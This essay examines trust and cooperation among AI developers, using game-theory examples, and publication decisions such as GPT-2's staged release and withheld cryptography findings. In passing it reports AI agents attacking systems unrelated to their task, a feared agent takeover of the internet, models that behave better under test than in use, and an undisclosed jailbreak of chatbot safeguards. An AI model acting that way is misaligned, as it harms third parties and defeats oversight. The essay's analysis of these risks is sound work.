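# Trust, openness and cooperation among AI researchers, and how publishers spread safety discussion

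## Why AI developers and researchers need to trust one another

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff and investment, but they also depend on one another to test their systems carefully, report dangers and share some of what they learn. A serious accident at one company can hurt the public and bring suspicion or hurried regulation on all of them. AI safety is research and practice aimed at keeping AI systems from causing harm, by accident or through misuse.

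A claim about AI safety usually passes through several groups, and few people along the way can check all of it themselves. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build models that are among the most capable today and know the most about them. University and independent researchers study those models, often with much less access. Government institutes test models and advise ministers. Publishers, from journals and conferences to online forums, decide which findings reach readers and in what form.

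This dependence became unusually public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One of his reasons, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal with little supervision) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic could take one of his proposed steps alone, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but common safety standards and limits on pace required the other companies to take part. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the heads of SpaceX and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay within nine hours, though they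 had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Any of these companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, as ABC News observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), but none wanted to do so alone.

### Trust, transparency and cooperation

Trust is the willingness to rely on another party's conduct or claims when being wrong would be costly. Transparency means giving others enough information to judge a claim or practice for themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines cooperation among developers as each maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety on the understanding that the others will do the same. They can still compete in everything else.

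Trust, openness and cooperation often go together, but each can occur without the others. A hospital that buys diagnostic software because of the maker's reputation trusts the maker but may know almost nothing about the product. A developer that publishes a frank list of the tests it skipped is open, but gives its readers good reason not to rely on it. Cooperation without trust is common in regulated trades. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper, gives the example of electronics manufacturers who switched to lead-free solder because European Union rules required it of anyone selling there. They did not have to trust their competitors' intentions. Trust can even work against cooperation, because a company that is confident its rival will spend six months on testing may see a chance to get ahead.

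More openness therefore does not guarantee more trust. Askell and colleagues claim that developers need some openness to establish trust at all, but they regard full transparency as neither necessary nor sufficient for holding developers to account. They would keep private data and easily misused systems closed.

### Where the norm comes from

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum, in September 2016. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind hoped it would break down barriers between the companies' AI teams and produce shared advice on hard ethical questions. Fortune (2016) reported that the founders did not intend to lobby governments. In the eighth of the Partnership's *Tenets*, members commit to "strive" for a culture of "cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI scientists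 and engineers. This wording is mild, as is their commitment to "endeavor to uphold" the tenets as a whole.

The evidence on whether this promise changed companies' behaviour is mixed. Access Now, a human rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to influence corporate behaviour and resigned in October 2020, after about a year. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This is one member's view, and Access Now wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, while the Partnership's joint publications did not support such bans. The Partnership's *Progress Through Partnership* records that by 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, had reported on how they adopted its framework for AI-generated media, though these are the companies' own accounts.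 For its second decade, the Partnership is asking for "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept".

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the *Asilomar AI Principles* in 2017. They are named after the Californian conference centre where academics and industry figures met that January. Principle 4 calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. Under Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", teams building AI systems should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".

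The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the Asilomar principles. They compiled opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list, surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles again, sometimes leaving several competing versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants. That figure therefore measures agreement among the participants after several rounds of editing towards agreement.

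The principles "are not legally binding," the Harvard professor Joshua Greene told Conn (2017) in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*. Greene thought their point was to settle expectations before anyone had a strong incentive to behave otherwise. Everyone Conn interviewed liked principle 4, but most of them worried about putting it into practice. Susan Craw, a professor at Robert Gordon University, expected it to work better in universities than in companies. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, asked what the culture it calls for would consist of and wanted "a next step". Patrick Lin, of California Polytechnic State University, doubted that there was a single AI community to have a culture at all. Conn also noticed that the principle does not distinguish between cooperating on safety and cooperating on development. The distinction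 matters a great deal to a company, because it can often share a method of testing for dangerous behaviour at little commercial cost, while sharing a training method may let a rival build the same product.

Bill Hibbard, a writer on AI ethics and safety, refused to sign the Asilomar AI Principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he pointed out that the two principles specifically about transparency cover only the causes of harm and the explanation of judicial decisions. He wanted developers to tell everyone what each advanced system is for and how it works. Without that, he argued, the public must trust "technology elites" both to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities, such as whose values count when people disagree. Principle 4 does not resolve his objection, because it covers openness among researchers and developers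 but not toward the public.

Hibbard anticipated the objection that openness about methods helps malicious developers. He answered that Volkswagen's emissions scandal showed that respectable firms also hide misconduct in secret software, and that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so, because data is the real barrier. The second argument is weaker now. By 2026 Amodei feared that a swarm of badly behaved agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, and on that timescale a year's head start matters a great deal. The first argument still holds, and it is a reason to let some outsider inspect a developer's work even where publishing it would be dangerous.

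### The collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, begin by asking why AI companies need a norm when unsafe products are usually bad for business. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make carelessness expensive, but all three put less pressure on AI companies. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, its makers struggle to measure its risks, and regulators would need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules.

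Competition makes matters worse if coming first is worth a lot. A company that cuts its testing moves faster and improves its expected place in the race. Its rivals' places fall, so they cut testing to win them back. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if they had all kept testing, but every system is more dangerous. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The premise that coming first is worth a lot may be wrong. Latecomers can learn from a pioneer's mistakes, and research on other industries suggests that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. The analysis is meant for the more pessimistic case, in which being first does bring a large advantage.

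They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The everyday examples come from OpenAI.

- High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual care is worth more, for instance because early safety norms prevent failures and misuse.
- Low exposure: a careful company loses less if a rival turns out to be careless. The solder rules had this effect, since a manufacturer who ignored them could not sell in the EU and so took no customers there from those who complied.
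- Low advantage: a company gains less by being careless while others are careful. A maker of USB connectors who departs from the standard ends up with a plug that does not fit most devices.
- Shared downside: mutual carelessness is worse for everyone. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies created and paid for a private body to evaluate their plants and share the results among them.

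Askell and colleagues derive four strategies from these. Developers can correct false beliefs about the risks and about how much rivals' interests conflict. They can do joint research on common problems, within the limits of antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. They can open more of their work to oversight, preferably in stages, so that neither side risks much at once. Developers, governments and customers can also reward high standards, with anything from public praise to early access to new computing hardware, and penalise low ones. Askell and colleagues argue from theory and did not test whether the strategies work. They call the paper the beginning of a research programme.

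### An invented example

In this example, two developers must each choose between care and haste without knowing what the other will do. Each cell in the table shows the payoff to the developer whose choice is on the left, and the same table applies to the other developer. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 6 | 1 |
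| Hasty developer | 8 | 3 |

A developer gets 8 rather than 6 by rushing if its rival is careful, and 3 rather than 1 if its rival rushes. Both therefore rush and get 3 each, when both could have had 6 by being careful. More trust would not change this, because a developer certain that its rival will be careful still does better by rushing.

Suppose a penalty, such as a fine or a loss of customers, cuts the reward for rushing against a careful rival from 8 to 5. Each developer now does best by matching its rival, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, care is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 5*p*, and haste is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Care is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3.

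This threshold connects two senses of trust, the belief that someone will behave well and the willingness to rely on them. A developer that sees a 60% chance that its rival will be careful thinks the rival will probably behave well but still rushes, whereas at 70% it takes care.

Protecting careful developers from loss lowers the level of trust they need to choose care. If a regulator keeps untested products off part of the market, for example, the payoff of a careful developer facing a hasty one might rise from 1 to 2. The expected payoff is then 2 + 4*p* for care and 3 + 2*p* for haste, so the threshold falls to 1/2. The developer who sees a 60% chance that its rival will be careful now chooses care, even though its trust in the rival hasn't changed.

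The design of the penalty also matters. If haste loses the same three points whatever the rival does, the hasty row of the first table becomes 5 and 0. Care then has the higher payoff in both columns, so neither developer needs to trust the other. Protecting the careful loser without reducing the temptation to rush can backfire. If the temptation stays at 8 and the careful loser's payoff rises from 1 to 4, care is the better choice only when *p* is below 1/3, so a developer that trusts its rival more has more reason to rush. Askell and colleagues mention such cases, called anti-coordination games, as exceptions to their rule that trust favours cooperation.

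Near a threshold, small changes in belief have large effects. If the threshold is 2/3, a rumour that lowers one developer's confidence in its rival from 70% to 60% leads it to rush, and a rival that sees this has reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues describe spirals of this kind in both directions, and say that some readiness to forgive can keep a misunderstanding from starting one. Credible information about a company's safety work can raise *p*, so rivals have a practical reason to be transparent with each other.

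### What the model leaves out

AI developers deal with one another repeatedly, so a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues therefore think a single-round game makes the prospects for cooperation look too gloomy. They also note that very fast progress would make development more like a single round. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, developers have less time to build a reputation or punish a breach.

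Trust is also harder to establish among more than two developers. Suppose one hasty rival is enough to leave a careful developer with the loser's payoff, and that each of five rivals is careful with probability 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all five are careful is about 59%, which is below the 2/3 threshold even though each one looks trustworthy. A single holdout can therefore undermine cooperation among the rest. Days after the chief executives' declarations, *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join an arrangement like the oil producers' cartel. Meta and five other companies did sign a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its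 terms as including "police yourselves". Chinese developers took part in neither the declarations nor the accord, and Berkowitz saw no comparable mood for restraint in China.

The two hypothetical developers know all the payoffs and can tell careful work from hasty work, but real companies may misjudge both. A company that underrates the danger, and values mutual haste at 5 instead of 3, will take care only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can also fail to cooperate unintentionally, because it did not foresee the consequences of investing too little in safety, and that vague agreements leave rivals unsure whether anyone has broken them. Goodwill does not solve these problems, so someone has to define acceptable testing and check that it was done.

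The table counts only what the developers gain and lose. Its largest omission is the effect on everyone else, who bear much of the harm from AI. Askell and colleagues mention defendants assessed by biased software, displaced workers and future generations, who cannot sue. If the developers each got 7 instead of 3 when both rushed, they would have no collective action problem to solve, but the public would still face the danger. Cooperation among companies can also cause harm. A price war is a collective action problem for sellers but benefits their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end it.

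For this reason, some critics agree with AI developers about the problem but don't trust them to solve it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. He also observed that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace Amodei proposed to set, and asked whether the industry should be regulating itself at all.

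## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a serious one in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They told the public that the weaknesses existed and urged a faster move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

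Most safety researchers face this choice on a smaller scale. Publishing a result lets others check it, build on it and prepare for the danger it describes, but some readers may want to cause that danger. Withholding it means everyone else has to trust the people who have it.

### The decision in order

A researcher can work through the decision in five steps.

1. List who could use the result, both to cause harm and to prevent it.
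2. Ask what each of them could already do without it.
3. Compare what defenders would gain with what attackers would gain. This depends heavily on whether a fix exists and how fast it could spread.
4. Separate the parts. The central idea, the detailed results, the code, the trained weights (the numbers a model learns and runs on) and a ready-made tool carry different risks.
5. Choose the most open form of release that deals with the risk.

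| Form of release | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Defenders gain more than attackers | Nobody can take it back |
| Omit details | One part, such as the code, carries most of the risk | Readers cannot fully check the result |
| Delay | A fix is on its way | Someone else may find the result first |
| Share privately | A few known people can build the defence | Everyone else must trust them |
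| Withhold | No defence exists and few people could find the result alone | Errors survive and others repeat the work |

Researchers can combine these forms. Anthropic and OpenAI shared their findings privately with the government, published a warning and withheld the methods.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Much of this procedure follows *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). An attacker gains little from a paper if he could discover the knowledge himself or learn it from other attackers, or if he cannot understand or apply it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

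Which attackers a publication helps depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight helps strong teams that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker teams, since a strong team can write its own from the paper, so withholding code stops some attackers but barely slows the strong ones. Trained weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model.

Researchers often argue that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision because every group could make it, and then everyone would publish. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is sound advice for a field that can agree on a norm, but a researcher who follows it alone may give up the credit and see another group publish the result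 anyway.

Publishing a problem helps defenders more if they didn't already know of it, if many people will work on it, and if a good solution exists and can spread easily. Software flaws meet most of these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and updates install automatically. Attackers can also find software flaws without help, because new ones keep appearing. Security researchers therefore have good reason to publish flaws once the maker has had time to fix them.

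AI researchers borrowed this reasoning, but Shevlane and Dafoe think it often doesn't carry over. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detection doesn't always help either. When the developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, filtered its output through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

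They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a "significant fraction of cases". The argument is theoretical, and it leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, which may outweigh a loss of security. It also fits some kinds of AI research better than others. A flaw in a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers resembles a software flaw, because the company can change the system for every user at once.

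The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 fall in between. A defence exists, but organisations everywhere have to install it, which takes far longer than a software update. Publishing the details would help attackers at once and most defenders only slowly, while a warning without them still gives defenders a reason to start. But withholding the methods helps only for a limited time, because others could discover them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

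Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July 2026, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The paper described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic still shared the research with the US government and industry before publishing it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

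### Openness and the race between developers

Publishing research can also do harm by speeding up a race, even if nobody misuses the research. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017), a philosopher then at Oxford, judged openness about safety measures and developers' goals plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities worried him more, because it could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives.

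Suppose a leading developer is twelve months ahead, and a safety method would delay its model by six. It can use the method and still finish first. If it publishes its techniques and its lead shrinks to two months, it can no longer use the method without losing its lead. Bostrom feared that developers might then be unable to win if they used any safety method that slowed development or reduced performance.

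He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and he did not conclude that developers should be closed. His long-term verdict depends partly on whose welfare counts. People alive today gain from fast progress because they may not live to see the benefits of slow progress, whereas future generations have more to gain from a careful transition. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, took seriously a different fear, that secrecy would leave the power to build general AI and choose its values to a few people. Most of this dispute doesn't apply to openness about safety work, but safety work is hard to separate from product development, since a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product.

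### GPT-2 and staged release, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It then tried staged release, publishing larger versions over time. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) lists versions with 124 million parameters (the adjustable values in a model) in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full version, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November. According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the pauses gave it time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

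OpenAI monitored how people used GPT-2 and found some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse". It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat and that a determined group could build its own model. OpenAI may have found no strong evidence because the model was not very dangerous, because delaying the release worked, or because OpenAI looked in the wrong places.

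Critics objected to the delay in releasing GPT-2 for different reasons. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, replicated the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. Gokaslan also pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them. Richard Socher of Salesforce at first denied that such models were dangerous, and later argued that the danger was a reason to release them, so that researchers could work on defences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, planned to release his own copy in defiance. He later decided not to. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but had to "question whether all the fanfare was warranted".

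Other groups had released larger models by November, so the last stage of the delay held back little that people couldn't already get elsewhere. OpenAI kept to its timetable to give the field one complete test case. Its policy director, Jack Clark, had similarly defended the exercise, arguing that developers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

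Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge the family of methods a paper belongs to, and not only the weaknesses of its particular model, because later models may fix those weaknesses. Some critics of the delay had said that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because nobody could steer what it wrote. The models Grover and CTRL soon began to solve that problem by taking instructions such as a headline.

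### MIRI's non-disclosure by default, 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, went much further than OpenAI. That November, MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that the institute would share less of its research by default, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall. Under the policy, someone had to argue for publishing a result, whereas most institutions publish unless someone argues against it.

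MIRI wanted to understand more clearly how intelligent systems work, but such insights might also help people build more powerful ones. Secrecy is most effective for insights like these if only a handful of people could discover them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case".

By 2024 MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, thought their past research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) had failed. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced a shift to policy and public outreach. Withholding research may have kept something dangerous from spreading, or it may have prevented criticism that would have revealed dead ends sooner. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the unpublished work.

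### The Partnership on AI's recommendations, 2021

OpenAI and MIRI had each made rules for themselves. On 6 May 2021 the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded forum, proposed rules for the whole field. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* contains six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

- Individual researchers should disclose more information in their papers and treat discussion of a result's consequences as normal.
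- Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project and praise researchers who identify bad ones.
- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

Early review matters because a team can still choose a safer design or plan a defence at the start of a project. By the time it has finished a paper, it has spent months on the work and needs the credit. But the recommendations were voluntary, and an internal review can serve purposes other than safety. Google had helped to found the Partnership, and within four years its AI laboratory had reportedly tightened its review of papers for commercial reasons.

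### Company practice in 2025 and 2026

Google and OpenAI began restricting publication in 2023 as competition grew, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its vetting stricter, citing seven current and former scientists there. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the rules were a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategically sensitive" papers about generative AI. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

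Secrecy can also harm the company. Bostrom noted that firms do open research partly to build the skill they need to keep up with the field. The data company Zeki linked DeepMind's rules to its trouble in attracting staff. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but only 18.6% three years later. The link rests only on timing, and staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned rivals' pay and shares, low morale and the shift from science to products.

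Developers also restrict who may use their models. The news digest *Frontier Labs* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners, while OpenAI launched an invitation-only cybersecurity product. Vetting lets some defenders start early but leaves others out. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the security executive Alex Stamos complained that White House restrictions had made models harder to use for defence. After the government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable model in June, the company brought it back with a safeguard that it admitted would refuse some harmless requests.

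*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release for models whose weights anyone can download. A model's tier would depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure.

The government now also has a say in some of these decisions, often privately. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that after months of private talks with developers, the Trump administration had asked them to pause their work on breaking encryption. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the National Security Agency (NSA) disputed such reports two days later.

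### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

A company can have both safety and commercial reasons for keeping the same secret, and it will usually prefer to talk about safety. Its conduct is better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives.

- Does it hold back good news as readily as bad? A dangerous result is dangerous whether or not it flatters the company. Suppressing a paper because Google's model came off worse protects Google's reputation.
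- Does the restriction cover only the dangerous part? Safety may justify leaving out a working attack, but rarely the error rates.
- What ends the delay? A safety delay should end when a fix is in place. A fixed six months for "strategically sensitive" papers looks more like protection of a lead.
- Would the company still withhold the result if its rivals already had it? If not, the reason is competitive.
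- Can someone without a stake examine the secret and publish a verdict? Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).
- Does the company act as if the danger were real? Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. That costs money and would make little sense if the warning were publicity.

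DeepMind reportedly held back work on OpenAI's weaknesses, a case that shows the limits of these tests. It might have wanted to protect OpenAI's users, or to keep OpenAI from publishing flaws in Google's models in return.

### How secrecy and disclosure go wrong

Secrecy can hide weak evidence. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that the company had published neither a comparison with existing security tools nor a false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. She said in the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that withholding the model also kept experts from validating the company's claims. Her criticism is fair however capable Mythos is, because publishing the comparison and the false-positive rate would not help an attacker.

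Withholding research also makes people repeat work. The students at Brown spent their time and computing power rebuilding a model that already existed. Some repetition is useful, since two companies that find similar weaknesses separately are more believable than one. But a team that never hears that a rival's safety method failed may spend months trying it, and publishing such failures is seldom dangerous.

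Disclosing a flaw before a fix exists also does damage. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze came from computer security, where researchers expect publication to lead to repairs, but locks can't be updated remotely as software can.

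### Two invented cases

A university team builds an auditing tool that detects when a model behaves better under test than in ordinary use. Developers, regulators and other researchers could use it, but a careless developer might train a model until it passed the audit without behaving any better. Large companies could probably build something similar, but small ones and most regulators could not, so publication helps people who want to audit models more than it helps developers who might misuse the tool. The main risk is in publishing the test questions, because a developer could train on them. The team should publish the method, the code and the error rates, but give a changing set of questions only to an independent tester. If the team also withholds the code in order to sell it, it should give that reason rather than cite safety.

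In the other case, a researcher finds a general way around the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. It takes no skill to use, so many people who could never have found it could do harm with it. The companies can fix the chatbots they run, but they cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Nearly all the risk comes from the working method. The researcher should report it privately to the developers, agree with them on a publication date, and then describe the type of weakness and how often the safeguards failed, but leave out the method.

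How long to delay publication depends on how soon someone else will find the weakness. If the chance is 10% a month, it reaches about 27% after three months and 72% after a year. Three months may be a reasonable wait for a repair, but a company that asks for a year is leaving its users exposed to a flaw that somebody else will probably have found by then. If the method is already circulating, there is little reason to wait, and the researcher should warn users at once. Downloaded models will stay vulnerable no matter when the researcher publishes, so the working method should stay private even after the companies have repaired their own models.

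## Choosing where safety work appears

After deciding what to publish, researchers choose a venue, which is any place where people publish or discuss research. Most scientists send their papers to journals, but AI researchers rely more on conferences, which review and publish full papers, and on preprint servers, which post papers before or without peer review (assessment by other experts). Safety researchers also use forums, company websites, newsletters and trade books, partly because much of their field grew up outside universities. The table gives typical times, which vary a good deal.

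| Venue | Time to appear | Who filters | Permanence | Credit for authors | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Minutes | Moderators and voters | Depends on the site's owner | High among insiders, low in universities | Safety specialists |
| Preprint server | Days | Moderators, who do not check correctness | High | Citations and proof of who was first | AI researchers |
| Workshop | 1–3 months | Reviewers, lightly | Varies | Modest | Specialists in one topic |
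| Conference | 4–6 months after a fixed deadline | Reviewers | High | High in computer science | AI researchers |
| Journal | Months to over a year | Reviewers and editors | High | High in most other fields | Academics |
| Company site | Whenever the company likes | The company | The company can edit or delete | Goes largely to the company | Customers, journalists, rivals |
| Newsletter | Days | Its writer | Varies | Attention only | Busy professionals |
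| Trade book | 1–2 years | Agents and editors | High | Public reputation | General public |

Few authors use only one venue. A team with a new experiment often posts a preprint when it submits the paper to a conference, then puts a shorter version on a forum. Most AI conferences allow this, though they forbid sending the same paper to two peer-reviewed venues at once. Workshops, small meetings usually attached to a conference, suit unfinished work. Most do not count as formal publication, so the author can submit a fuller version elsewhere.

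Newsletters matter because nobody can read everything. From 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, summarised new safety research each week in the *Alignment Newsletter* and gave his own opinion separately. A newsletter reflects its writer's blind spots and sometimes their interests. Jack Clark, for example, kept writing *Import AI*, a widely read weekly, while working at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, which he co-founded.

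### The Alignment Forum

The people who run a venue decide what counts as a contribution, and they influence which authors get noticed and what newcomers read first. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment, explained their choices in unusual detail.

The team behind LessWrong, a larger discussion site popular with safety researchers, opened a test version of the Alignment Forum in July 2018 and launched the full site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum. It replaced a site devoted to one theoretical approach. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* said that open discussion helped newcomers get involved, but argued that researchers also had needs "best met with a semi-private forum". The founders wanted to serve both groups, which was hard to do on one site. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, emphasised the newcomers and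 promised better introductory reading. The founders thought that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or a conference, but that a website could now offer faster and more thorough review.

They solved this by joining the two sites. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and Forum members can promote good LessWrong posts to the Forum. Readers vote on posts, and votes from users with high scores count for more. Each site scores users separately, so popularity on LessWrong does not by itself give an author standing on the Forum.

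Membership of the AI Alignment Forum is hard to get. The Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* put the number of members at about 50 to 100 and warned that working professionally on alignment was not enough to join. Several existing members also had to be excited about a candidate's work. This is a demanding standard for an author but a more reasonable one for an editor, and members are partly editors because they can promote other people's posts. In August 2021 the Forum made it easier for non-members to submit work directly. Its *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* promises a decision within three days, which is faster than most journals, and at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection.

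The founding group's tastes probably influenced what counted as a contribution. Before the launch, the organisers asked 34 invited testers to rate from 1 to 5 how often they wanted to see different kinds of post. New theory like MIRI's scored 4.4, and experimental work like that of the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind scored 4.2. Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive scored 2.2.

The rules also affected who got noticed. A moderator quoted in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* listed several routes to membership, including being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work. A researcher complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that the moderators had refused an application "after a long and opaque process". The applicant had just co-written summaries of 70 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens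 inside a model. A moderator conceded in reply that the team might have a blind spot for such work, because its authors could publish in ordinary computer science journals, which the moderators did not follow closely.

Newcomers took the Forum's reading list seriously. One who found it in late 2021 started with *Embedded Agency*, a series on the theory of agents, because it was listed first. The newcomer found it a confusing introduction and took some time to realise there was much else to read. A later commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability.

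Publishing on a forum first makes the most sense for unfinished ideas. An author can get specialists' objections to a rough argument within a day, and can report a failed experiment that no journal would print. But votes measure whether readers like a post, and readers of a specialist forum share many of the author's assumptions. *Review AI Alignment posts* reported that many people in the field wanted more of a review process, although its author hesitated to build an official one because the field was too young to agree on standards of quality. Posts are also harder for outsiders to find and cite. Joseph Carlsmith's much-discussed report on the risk from power-seeking AI reached a preprint server more than a year after he first published it.

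A forum can also be harder to get into than a conference. The researcher the moderators turned down found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and to discuss it there, than to get a post onto the Forum. Forums are useful for finding flaws in an idea, but an author who posts only there may never reach the academics best placed to test it.

### Safety papers at the main AI conferences

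ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the leading machine learning conferences. A classification published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 onwards, except those for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper. Counting fairness separately from safety follows a long-standing split between safety and ethics researchers, and drawing the boundary elsewhere would change the totals.

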